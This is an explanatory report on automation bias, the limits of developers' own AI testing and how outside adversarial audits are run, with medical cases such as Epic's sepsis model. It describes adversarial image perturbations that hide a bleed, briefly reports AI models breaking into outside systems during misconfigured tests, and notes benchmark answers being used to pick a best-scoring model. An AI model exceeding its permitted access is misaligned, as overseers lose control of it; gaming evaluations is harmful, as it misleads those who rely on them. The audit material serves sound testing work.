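A narrower default can meet most of these objections. A social worker can visit the child the same day, because a visit, unlike taking the child away, is itself a check. Police can still arrest a suspect on other evidence, such as a witness's account, because the default only bars them from acting on the software's output alone. The agency can agree not to reclaim money it paid because of its own delay, though it then has to accept some loss to fraud. The default is hardest to defend when the danger is immediate and the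 software's output is the only evidence.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act contains a version of this default. It forbids acting on a match from remote biometric identification, such as a face search of camera footage, until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can exempt police, migration, border and asylum authorities from this requirement as disproportionate, which leaves a gap where liberty is most at risk. A second reviewer also adds less protection than it seems if both people see the same photograph and the same confidence score.

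### How well people catch a machine's errors

Sánchez regards an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues as the clearest estimate of how strongly incorrect advice sways a reader. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale for breast cancer, and showed them ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product, which the researchers had simulated. To build trust, the first ten ratings were all correct, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

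Suppose software is wrong on 5% of scans. If a wrong suggestion had no effect on readers who are right about 80% of the time, the software and the reader would both be wrong on about 1% of all scans. At the rates in this experiment, both would be wrong on 2.7% of scans with very experienced readers and 4% with inexperienced ones, who would correct only a fifth of the software's errors. The figures for a clinic are unknown. The readers in the experiment knew that no patient depended on their answers, and 12 errors in 40 is far more than software in clinical use makes. A lower error rate could make the problem worse, because people who rarely see a mistake have more reason to trust the software.

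Experience protected readers better in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, in which nine readers each examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the software raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers gave 19 normal ratings out of 30 without AI and 7 with it. Very experienced readers gave 19 either way. With so few readers, the contrast with the mammogram experiment could be chance, or aneurysms may be easier to rule out by looking again.

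Language models affect doctors in a similar way. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial that randomly assigned 44 doctors in Pakistan to two groups. All had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, with the option of consulting ChatGPT's recommendations. For one group, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. That group averaged 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the other, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment. If the errors affected only the three altered cases, scores on those cases dropped by about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* adds that only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT.

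A doctor who agrees with an AI's wrong answer might have made the same mistake without it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) reports an experiment in which thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. A computer decided at random whether the doctors saw the AI's suggestions, which the AI produced even when they could not see them. When its main suggestion was wrong, 55.8% of the doctors' first diagnoses matched it if they could see it, and 38.8% if they could not. The 17-point difference may be automation bias, although it was not statistically conclusive.

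The 38.8% also weakens the case for relying on a doctor as the backup. Even without seeing the AI's answer, the doctors often made the same mistake, presumably because the same features of a case misled both. The AI still helped overall. The doctor's list of up to three diagnoses included the right one in 74.6% of consultations with the AI, compared with 62.3% without it. The cases were deliberately difficult, and one author is affiliated with the company that makes the AI.

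The effect may be smaller in routine work. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared physicians' notes from real consultations with and without a chatbot's assistance and found no detectable difference. This suggests that the physicians were not copying the chatbot's assessments wholesale. The comparison does not show what they did when the chatbot was wrong, which is when a fallback matters.

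A person who takes over may also reject good advice. Sánchez describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 doctors worked through difficult written cases. The median score was 76% for doctors with access to GPT-4 and 74% for those without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Written cases suit a language model because someone has already examined the patient and chosen the relevant facts. Still, passing a case to a person reduces errors only if the person is more accurate than the software on that kind of case.

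### Whether the person keeps the skill

Software that abstains hands a person the cases that are hardest for it, so that person needs to be good at them. But if the software handles most of the work, the person may get out of practice.

The best-known evidence of this is a Polish study of colonoscopy, summarised in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025). In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. Four centres introduced AI that marks suspicious growths on the screen. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with 648 done without AI in the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones.

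AI may not have caused the drop. Venet Osmani pointed out in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that the centres did 1,382 colonoscopies in the later period, counting those with AI. Tired or hurried doctors might have found fewer growths anyway. Osmani also questioned whether doctors with an average of nearly 28 years' experience could lose skill in three months, and suggested that they might have changed their habits instead. Zhou notes that the study did not report how long the doctors spent looking, and that the number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed.

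A later trial in Norway found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before they used AI and 27.2% after it was removed. For the seven less experienced doctors, the figures were 31.9% and 36.3%, but the increase disappeared when the analysis adjusted for which doctor did each examination. Some of these seven did only a few examinations in the last phase.

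The Norwegian result makes a large, general loss of skill less likely, and its margin of error for experienced doctors rules out a relative drop as big as the Polish one. But the two studies measured different things, and the Norwegian count left out polyps smaller than 5 millimetres, which are easy to overlook and which doctors might be most tempted to leave to the software. Neither study followed doctors who had worked with AI for many years.

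### What oversight laws require

In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, Htin argues that lawmakers demand a human overseer without making sure the overseer can do the job. Htin's examples include Article 14 of the AI Act, which requires people to oversee high-risk systems, and a California proposal to require human approval before AI acts on critical infrastructure. Besides automation bias, Htin points to how attention fades when people passively watch a machine that nearly always works.

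In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was streaming a television show. Prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide, and Uber reached a civil settlement with the victim's family. Htin calls a person in this position a "liability sponge", because the person takes the blame for a design that depended on attention people cannot sustain. Officials who use risk scores in child welfare are in a similar position. People blame them for ignoring the data if they override the score and a child dies, and for the bias if they follow a biased score.

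This criticism is partly unfair to the AI Act. Article 14 requires makers to design each high-risk system so that overseers can understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. But the Act sets no minimum time per case, maximum caseload per person or share of errors that an overseer must catch. An organisation could give a trained and authorised reviewer far too much work and still appear to comply.

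On the road, even a well-trained overseer may have too little time. The car described earlier needs 40 metres to brake from 20 metres per second. If its driver takes three seconds to look up, understand the danger and press the pedal, the car covers another 60 metres, so it must alert the driver at least 100 metres before the obstacle. An automatic brake with a half-second delay needs only 50 metres. Driver monitoring, used by Tesla and others, may shorten the driver's delay but cannot remove it. This car therefore needs an automatic fallback for any hazard that appears less than 100 metres away.

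There is more room to improve human review when a decision allows minutes or hours, starting with the time spent on each case. A benefits officer who must review 200 marked claims in an eight-hour day has 2.4 minutes for each, barely enough to read the software's conclusion. A limit of 40 claims would allow 12 minutes each. Htin also favours deliberate delays. For example, a judge could have to write down reasons for a sentence before seeing a risk score, then explain any disagreement with it. This should reduce the score's influence on the judge, though it cannot catch errors that the judge and the software make independently.

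There is little evidence on whether training helps. The doctors in Pakistan had 20 hours of it and still followed wrong advice, but the trial had no untrained group, so the training may have prevented even worse results. Htin recommends practising with failures, including simulations in which a diagnostic system gives false answers. Dratsch and colleagues built trust by starting with ten correct ratings, and a trainer could try starting with several wrong ones to reduce it.

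Changes to the display have better support. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a 2026 trial in which 72 AI-trained doctors worked on six cases, three of which came with wrong advice from ChatGPT. Half the doctors saw only the advice. The other half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, plus an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each case, which the researchers derived from three other language models. Doctors with the extra information scored 7.6 points higher, with a margin of error from 1.4 to 13.9. The trial cannot separate the effect of the test accuracy from that of the case ratings. The traffic light would also falsely reassure doctors whenever all the models made the same mistake.

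*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations of the software's reasoning do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong answers. It also found that people defer more when an answer is harder to check. That may be why AI has worked well in breast screening, where it can direct a reader to a particular spot. Sánchez reports that in a Swedish trial of 105,934 women, screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading by two people, and reduced the reading workload by 44%.

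Staffing has to cover bad days as well as average ones, as Waymo's backlog showed. An organisation can also measure whether its overseers are catching errors. Sánchez proposes studying how often clinicians disagree with the software and how well they perform without it. A hospital could also add old scans with known diagnoses to the daily work, each with a deliberately wrong AI label, and use a safeguard to keep them out of patients' records. If the radiologists correct 45 of 50 labels, the hospital has some reason to rely on them as a fallback, but if they correct only 10, it needs a different fallback.

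## Why is the developer's own testing not enough?

A hospital can test its radiologists by planting wrong labels in their work, but it often relies on the developer's own tests of the software. Developers seldom have enough cases to prove that failures are rare. They can overlook a fault in their own assumptions, and they cannot test everywhere customers will use the product. Outside testers share some of these problems.

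### How many clean trials a claim needs

Suppose a developer claims that its software misses fewer than 1 bleed in 10,000. In the developer's tests, the software caught the bleed in all 1,000 scans that contained one. Software that misses 1 bleed in 500 would have about a one in seven chance of catching all 1,000.

If the chance of failure on each trial is p, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After n clean trials, a tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. For the 1,000 clean scans, that means a miss rate below about 3 in 1,000. To show a rate below 1 in 10,000, the tester needs about 30,000 clean scans, or about 47,000 scans if the software misses one.

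Many critical systems must fail far less often than that. Koopman and Wagner's figure for passenger transport is one catastrophic failure per billion hours, which would take 3 billion hours without such a failure to support. A fleet of 10,000 vehicles running day and night would need 34 years, and any update that changed the software's behaviour would restart the count. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that developers cannot reach this level by trying harder with everyday methods, and need different ways to build and justify the system.

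The rule also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. If 2% of the 30,000 scans are of children, the developer has only 600 clean trials for children, enough to claim fewer than 1 miss in 200.

The same arithmetic applies to an outside tester, so the rule is a reason to doubt a clean record, whoever compiled it, but is not in itself an argument for using outsiders. Someone who deliberately looks for failures may learn more from a few hundred hard cases than from thousands of easy ones, although the results will not show how often failures occur in ordinary use.

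### What Epic's first sepsis model had learned

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and early treatment saves lives. The Epic Sepsis Model, which the US medical records company Epic Systems released in 2018, scores hospital patients' risk of sepsis. In 2021, University of Michigan researchers published the check described earlier. They found that the model caught only a third of sepsis cases, even though it raised alerts on 18% of patients, according to NHLBI, the US government's heart, lung and blood institute.

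Researchers often summarize such a model's performance with its AUROC, the chance that it gives a patient with sepsis a higher score than a patient without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites, but the Michigan researchers got 0.63.

*Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, in Healthcare IT News, reports Epic's reply that the researchers had used a hypothetical set-up with a low alert threshold and without the tuning that hospitals do before real use. The low threshold cannot explain the missed cases, because lowering it produces more alerts and fewer misses, and the threshold does not affect the AUROC. Epic also pointed to researchers in Colorado who had found its model more accurate than their hospitals' existing warning score, which is a fair point for a hospital choosing between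 the two.

The two sides had also defined sepsis differently. MedCity News (2021) reported criticism that Epic had trained the model on billing codes and counted sepsis as starting when a clinician intervened. Antibiotics were among the model's inputs. A model built this way can score well by detecting signs that doctors already suspect sepsis, which is of little use as an early warning. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that in a later Michigan study, the model did no better than a coin toss when researchers used only data from before patients had tests or treatment.

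Epic could have made this mistake in good faith. If a developer trains and tests a model with the same flawed definition, the test will not reveal the flaw.

Developers also have a financial reason not to test their products too thoroughly. *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2025) argues that internal auditing easily becomes "safety-washing", which reassures the public without making the product safer. Evidence about motives is hard to get, but outsiders can compare a company's figures with their own. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for several Epic products.

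| Epic tool | Epic's AUROC | Outsiders' pooled AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis, version 1 | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 |
| End-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Deterioration in hospital | 0.80 | 0.79 |

Epic's figure was higher every time, by between 0.01 and about 0.15. Patel and colleagues suggest innocent causes, including models fitted too closely to their original data and differences between groups of patients. The comparison shows that buyers should not accept a maker's figures without checking them, but it does not establish why the figures are too high.

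### The same model in another hospital

A developer can test at only a few sites. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of Epic's first sepsis model that covered more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals. Patel and colleagues' review gives AUROCs from 0.54 at the worst hospital to 0.72 at the best, all below the range Epic reported. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range of 0.47 to 0.83 across outside studies, so a hospital could not have learned from Epic's figures, or from one outside study, how well the model would work on its own wards.

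A hospital's own patients can also change after testing, and no test in 2018 could have included patients with COVID-19. Fierce Healthcare reported that at 24 hospitals, daily sepsis alerts rose 43% in the three weeks after the first COVID-19 case, while the number of patients fell 35%. So alerts per patient more than doubled. Some of the extra alerts may have been correct, since the remaining patients were sicker, but the University of Michigan switched the alerts off in April 2020 because staff complained so much.

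Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in November 2022, which each hospital trains on its own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated it on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems. Catching 60% of sepsis cases required an alert threshold of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have missed many more cases. Each hospital therefore has to run a local test, or pay someone else to run it, to find the right threshold.

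### COMPAS and two meanings of "fair"

Outsiders may also measure something the developer did not. COMPAS, a score sold by the US company Northpointe, estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. For *Machine Bias* (2016), the news organisation ProPublica used a public records request to obtain the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and compared them with those people's criminal records over the following two years.

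Among defendants with no new offence on record, COMPAS rated 45% of the black defendants medium or high risk, compared with 23% of the white ones. Among those who did reoffend, it rated 28% of the black defendants low risk, compared with 48% of the white ones. ProPublica concluded that the score was biased against black people.

Northpointe replied that year that a given rating meant much the same for both groups. Of the defendants rated medium or high, 63% of black defendants and 59% of white defendants reoffended, so the score was close to fair by this measure.

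Both sets of figures were correct. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) and *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) proved that such measures conflict whenever one group reoffends more often than the other, unless the predictions are perfect.

Suppose two groups have 1,000 people each, and 500 people in the first and 300 in the second will reoffend. A score flags 60% of the reoffenders in each group, and 60% of the people it flags in each group reoffend. In the first group, it flags 300 people correctly and 200 wrongly, so it wrongly flags 40% of the 500 who would not reoffend. In the second, it flags 180 correctly and 120 wrongly, so it wrongly flags about 17% of the 700 who would not reoffend.

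Chouldechova's formula gives the same result for any numbers:

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − m)

Here p is the share of the group that reoffends, v is the share of flagged people who reoffend, and m is the share of reoffenders who were not flagged. If v and m are the same for both groups but p differs, the false positive rates must differ. In Broward County, p was 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. Those figures come from arrest records, which depend on where police look for crime as well as on who commits it.

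Better engineering could reduce errors, but it could not make all the measures equal while the recorded rates differed. Someone has to decide which errors matter more, and a developer that publishes only the measure its product passes has made that decision for everyone else. An outside audit can at least make that decision public.

### A stress test of ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested the chatbot's advice on how soon people need care. Doctors wrote 30 cases, each with and without findings such as blood tests, which made 60 patient descriptions. The researchers gave the chatbot 16 versions of each description, changing the patient's race and sex, adding obstacles such as a lack of insurance,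 or adding a friend or relative who played down the symptoms. The chatbot had to recommend staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24–48 hours or going to the emergency department.

For clear emergencies, 33 of the 64 answers (52%) recommended seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours. All 64 answers concerned either a worsening asthma attack or diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In one asthma case, the chatbot mentioned an early sign of failing breathing but then explained it away, partly because the patient could still speak in full sentences.

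Another 128 answers about stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a torn aorta contained no such error. The 3/n rule would put the error rate for these emergencies below about 2.3%, but the answers were variations on only four illnesses, so they are much weaker evidence than 128 separate cases.

In borderline cases, the recommendation shifted in 32 of 240 answers when a friend or relative offered reassurance, and in 8 of 240 without it. Most of the new recommendations were still ones that doctors would accept.

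The researchers also checked when the chatbot displayed a banner with a suicide helpline. A 27-year-old said he had thought about taking a lot of pills. The banner appeared in all 16 versions of his case without test results, but in none of the 16 that added normal blood tests, which have no bearing on the risk of suicide. It appeared for only four of 14 descriptions of suicidal patients, and was more reliable for a patient who had not thought of a method than for patients who had. A developer that checked only whether the banner worked for a typical suicidal message could easily have missed these failures.

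An OpenAI spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study's design was a "misleading reflection" of how the product performs in real use. Medical Economics reported the company's argument that ChatGPT Health is built for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions. OpenAI added that only a limited number of people had access and that it was still improving safety.

### When the outside test misleads

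Another outside team then examined the test itself. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the basic version of each of the 60 descriptions to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They could not test ChatGPT Health, which was unavailable in their region.

On the four emergency descriptions, the six models chose less urgent care than the emergency department 17% of the time under the original instructions. This rose to 50% when the researchers rewrote the descriptions in a patient's words and let the models answer freely. It was 21% when the models had to answer the same rewritten messages with a single letter.

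Much of the difference came from the scoring. A typical free-form answer about ketoacidosis told the patient to check their blood sugar and ketones, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high. The scorers had to match this to one of four lettered options, and often chose "within 24–48 hours". A doctor who reviewed a sample of the answers also disagreed that the asthma case clearly needed the emergency department.

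The 52% is therefore a poor estimate of how often ChatGPT Health fails in everyday use. In Ramaswamy and colleagues' data, it answered three of the four basic emergency descriptions correctly, and the high failure rate appeared only across all 16 versions. The finding about the helpline banner is more reliable because nobody had to interpret whether a banner appeared, though people in real conversations might trigger it more or less often.

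Real use can also be harder than a test. UCSF CODEX's *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* describes an experiment in which chatbots gave accurate advice on their own but did much worse when members of the public supplied the information. People left out details or misread the answers. A test may therefore overstate a chatbot's safety if it uses doctors' tidy descriptions, or understate it if the chatbot isn't allowed to ask follow-up questions.

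Ordinary benchmarks, which include no attempts to trick the model, also reveal dangerous errors. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports such a benchmark on breathing problems. In high-risk cases, ChatGPT-5.5 recommended too little urgency in 4 of 50 answers, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 8 and Grok 4.1 in 11. However, *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a review of studies of AI triage, found under-triage rates of 2–17% and no reports of serious harm that the studies attributed to the AI. In one of those studies, reviewers found that none of 21 critical assessments had put a patient at risk. By the 3/n rule, as many as one in seven such assessments could still be dangerous.

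### What only the developer may know

Epic's own testing found that the second sepsis model gives unreliable scores in a patient's first hour if no blood count is available, and the company told hospitals to ignore those scores. Wong and colleagues followed this advice. Outsiders who did not know about the advice might have blamed the model for errors that a properly run hospital would never act on.

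The advice also removes difficult patients from the results. At Michigan, 30% of the patients with sepsis met the criteria within that first hour and without a blood count, so the model could not have warned anyone about them, and its accuracy figures leave them out. Although developers know best how a product is supposed to be used, outsiders are more likely to ask what happens to the patients that use doesn't cover.

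Manheim and colleagues note that outsiders who see only the finished model can miss some tampering with its training data. They want auditors to examine how a company builds its systems. This requires the company's cooperation, which can compromise the test. Their example is FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. OpenAI had undisclosed access to the problems and many of the answers. Even a company that never trains on such answers can use them to pick the version of its model that scores best.

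These objections support using both internal and outside tests. A developer can search its code, training data and past failures, while outsiders can question its definitions and try settings it never considered.

### Whether audits lead to repairs

The best-known evidence comes from face-analysis software. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Gebru tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ on photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Africa and Europe. Each product classified the faces as male or female. All three were least accurate on women with darker skin.

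Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and published the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). Microsoft's error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen from 20.8% to 1.5%, Face++'s from 34.5% to 4.1% and IBM's from 34.7% to 17.0%. They also tested two companies that the first audit had left out. Amazon had an error rate of 31.4% for the same group, and Kairos, a smaller US company, had one of 22.5%.

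The contrast suggests that public criticism prompted the repairs, since general progress in the technology should have helped Amazon and Kairos too. But five companies are a small sample, and they were not chosen at random. The second test also reused the first test's photographs, so a company could have improved more on those than on faces in general.

Epic's case is similar. After the Michigan study, the company adopted an international consensus definition of sepsis. It told Becker's Hospital Review that this definition had not existed when it developed the first model. Wong and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 for the second version, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first at the same four health systems. The second version still ranked patients well when they counted only scores from before doctors had ordered antibiotics or the usual tests, a condition under which the first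 version did badly. This time Epic's own figures, 0.83 to 0.86, were close to the outsiders'.

The new model only partly fixes the problem. At the threshold that catches 60% of sepsis cases, 74% to 87% of the patients it flagged did not have sepsis. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first version. Publishing a fault does not oblige anyone to act on it. For years, for example, Tesla did not answer safety recommendations that US crash investigators sent it in 2017.

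## How is an outside adversarial audit done, and what can it prove?

Suppose the invented hospital had hired outside auditors to examine its scan-sorting software a few months before the scanner company changed its image processing. The auditors would agree with the hospital on what to test, arrange access to the software and search for scans that make it fail. They would then test the software, the night staff and the fallback together, grade the faults, retest after repairs and write a report.

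### Agreeing on scope and hazards

The scope covers one version of the software, the hospital's two scanners and the night shift. The auditors also list what they leave out and why, so that nobody later assumes they checked everything. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for auditing the companies that build the most advanced AI, recommends including these exclusions in the final report. It also recommends letting auditors widen the scope partway through, since some problems appear only during testing.

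The worst harm on the hospital's list is that a patient with a bleed waits until morning. To find possible causes, the auditors can start from *Faster but Not Truer, Part 2*, an article on AI in health economics, which lists four kinds of failure to expect in clinical AI. The software may aim at the wrong target, do badly at a new site, get worse after installation or mislead the people who use it. The article's example of a wrong target is a risk score, applied to about 200 million Americans, that used the cost of patients' care to estimate their need and so passed over many Black patients. The hospital's software could have a similar fault if the developer trained it on radiologists' original reports, because every scan with an overlooked bleed would have counted as healthy.

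Before any testing, the hospital and the auditors agree that missing more than 2% of bleeds is a failure, so neither side can pick a more convenient limit after seeing the results.

### What each kind of access reveals

How much the auditors can find depends on what the developer lets them see. The table applies the categories from *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) to the hospital.

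| Access | What the auditors get | What they might find |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only ("black-box") | The software's answers to scans they submit | Missed bleeds on blurred scans |
| Some internals ("grey-box") | A few internal values, such as exact probabilities | Scans on which the software was nearly wrong |
| All internals ("white-box") | The model's weights, its internal signals and the ability to retrain it | Tiny image changes that hide a bleed, or signs that the software relies on the make of scanner |
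| Documents and staff ("outside-the-box") | Training data, code, internal test results and help from the developer's engineers | Gaps in the training images, or warnings the developer already had |

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats queries as the minimum for a useful audit, because they provide concrete evidence about the system itself. Casper and colleagues argue that queries are not enough. Nobody can try every possible image, and a developer that knows the test scans can correct the answers to those scans without fixing the underlying fault.

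Auditors who have the model's weights can calculate how a small change to each pixel would affect the software's score for bleeding. They then change every pixel slightly to lower the score. Suppose a scan has 250,000 pixels, and each change lowers the score by 0.0002 points on a 100-point scale. If the effects add up, the score falls by 50 points, although the scan looks the same to a radiologist. Auditors who can only submit scans and see the results can estimate the right changes by running many trial scans. They can also develop an attack on a similar model and try it on this one.

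*Deceptive Tricks in Artificial Intelligence*, a paper on attacks against eye-disease software, found no reports of real attacks on medical AI. Ordinary image blur is probably a greater risk to hospitals than sabotage, so vulnerability to such attacks mainly shows that the software is fragile. The researchers had offered several times to test companies' commercial models with these attacks, but no company agreed.

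Internal access also helps auditors look for shortcuts. For example, if most scans showing bleeds come from the emergency department's scanner, the software may have partly learned to recognise that scanner. *Toward universal representations of the living* suggests a check in which auditors keep the part of the model that turns a scan into a list of numbers, and train a small second program to predict from those numbers which scanner took the image. In work that the article cites, neural networks could identify the hospital system behind a chest X-ray almost perfectly. Accurate predictions prove only that the numbers contain information about the scanner, so the auditors would next compare how often the software misses bleeds on each of the two scanners. If the second program does no better than chance, the software is less likely to be using the shortcut, though Casper and colleagues acknowledge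 that such methods are imperfect.

The developer's documents can save auditors much searching. In this example, the training records show that every image came from the old image processing, which leads the auditors straight to the software's most dangerous weakness. Internal test reports also show how the developer responded to problems it found, which a court may later want to know.

Developers worry that auditors will leak their models. Casper and colleagues suggest running the auditors' programs on the developer's servers, so that the weights never leave, or bringing the auditors to a secure room on site. The International Atomic Energy Agency already inspects nuclear facilities on site, with more than 300 inspectors. The test scans need protection too, and Brundage and colleagues say that developers should not watch the tests or train on them. Tests also need containment. Anthropic disclosed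 in July 2026 that its models had broken into three outside organisations' systems during misconfigured tests.

### Searching for failures and counting them

In the adversarial search, the auditors pick the smallest bleeds, add blur, lower the contrast and keep whatever makes the software fail. Suppose they collect 100 scans this way and the software misses 25 of the bleeds. A single miss proves that the software can fail like this. But 25% is not its miss rate on an ordinary night, because the auditors chose the scans for their difficulty.

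A search that found nothing would have proved little. Casper and colleagues point out that, without further assumptions, no finite number of queries can guarantee how a system will behave. The 3/n rule also does not apply to hand-picked scans.

To estimate the miss rate, the auditors randomly select 1,000 of the past year's scans that showed a bleed. The software misses 10, or 1%. Allowing for chance, the true rate is probably between 0.5% and 1.8%, which is under the agreed limit. Radiologists also reread a sample of the supposedly normal scans, because the count would otherwise leave out bleeds that everyone missed.

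A random sample of past scans cannot include a kind of image the hospital has not used yet. The training records prompt the auditors to ask the scanner company whether it plans to change its image processing, and they learn that it does. To measure the effect on the software, they choose 200 recent scans with bleeds at random and have the company rebuild the images with the new processing. The software misses the bleed in 60 of them, or 30%. If one of the two scanners switches to the new processing and each scanner handles half the patients, the overall miss rate will be 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 30% = 15.5%.

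### Testing the software with its users and its fallback

Several parts can each work properly and still fail when someone joins them together. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, looked for audits that deal with this problem. They screened 4,259 documents and kept 58, about a third of them on healthcare. They describe three places to look, with a hospital example of each:

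- **Between the parts of one system.** Patients' records may reach a diagnostic model in the wrong format.
- **Between the system and its surroundings.** Doctors may not use the software's recommendations as its designers expected.
- **Between two AI systems.** A language model may summarise a patient's record badly, and a separate risk model may then use that summary.

Most of the work Davis and colleagues found falls short of what aviation calls an audit. Nearly two-thirds of the documents proposed a method instead of applying an existing one. Nearly three-quarters relied on internal auditing, and fewer than 5% referred to an established standard. Only 6.9% assessed oversight, meaning who has the authority to make or overrule decisions. Some were presented as audits of a whole system but measured only the model's accuracy. Davis and colleagues searched in late 2024 and excluded the formal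 standards of bodies such as ISO, so they may have missed newer or more formal practice.

At the hypothetical hospital, the auditors send marked test scans all the way from the scanner to the radiologist's screen instead of loading them straight into the software, because a correct alert may still appear in a window nobody opens at night.

They also switch the sorting off for one night, with extra staff standing by, to see whether reading scans in order of arrival works. Suppose 10 scans arrive every hour and the radiologist can read 8. After ten hours, 20 scans are waiting, and the last patient in the queue will wait another two and a half hours. The hospital's fallback therefore needs a second radiologist for part of the night.

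### Grading, retesting and reporting

The auditors grade each fault by how much harm it could do, how often it would happen and whether anything else would catch it. They grade the problem with the new processing as critical because it could kill patients, it affects 30% of bleeds on those images, and no radiologist would look at the missed scans until morning. They tell the hospital about it the same day instead of waiting for their report. They grade the slow fallback as serious rather than critical because it matters only when the sorting is off.

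The developer then retrains the software on images with the new processing. The auditors retest it on scans the developer has never seen. They also repeat the random-sample test, since retraining may have made the software worse on the old images.

An audit report should describe a fault even after the company has repaired it. Manheim and colleagues argue that a company has already failed to build a safe system if it brings an unsafe one to an audit expecting to fix it there. If the company repairs the system quietly, other companies and the public learn nothing from the failure. Manheim and colleagues would be suspicious of a company whose records showed no safety failures before the auditors arrived. *Beyond ideals* describes AI audit frameworks in which reports include test results, plans for reducing risk and any changes that developers make afterwards.

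Under the proposal by Brundage and colleagues, the company can correct factual errors in a draft, and the auditors record the company's objections. The board receives the full report, and the public gets a summary. Each conclusion lapses when the conditions it depends on change. The hospital's certificate would name the software version and the type of image processing, so a change to either would suspend it until someone had checked again.

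Software can also get worse without a version change. *Faster but Not Truer, Part 2* cites a study of four clinical AI systems in use, in which the systems' probabilities became unreliable earlier and more consistently than their rankings of patients by risk. A hospital that monitored only the rankings could miss the decline.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Two auditors can both report finding no serious problems even if one spent three weeks sending queries and the other spent a year reading internal records. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to show this difference.

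| Level | Time and access | What auditors can detect | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months; queries and a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that only skilled probing reveals; any deliberate concealment |
| 2. Moderate | Months; some internals, logs, records of decisions and staff interviews | Negligent or sloppy practice; selective use of favourable results | Problems in areas they did not sample; sophisticated fraud |
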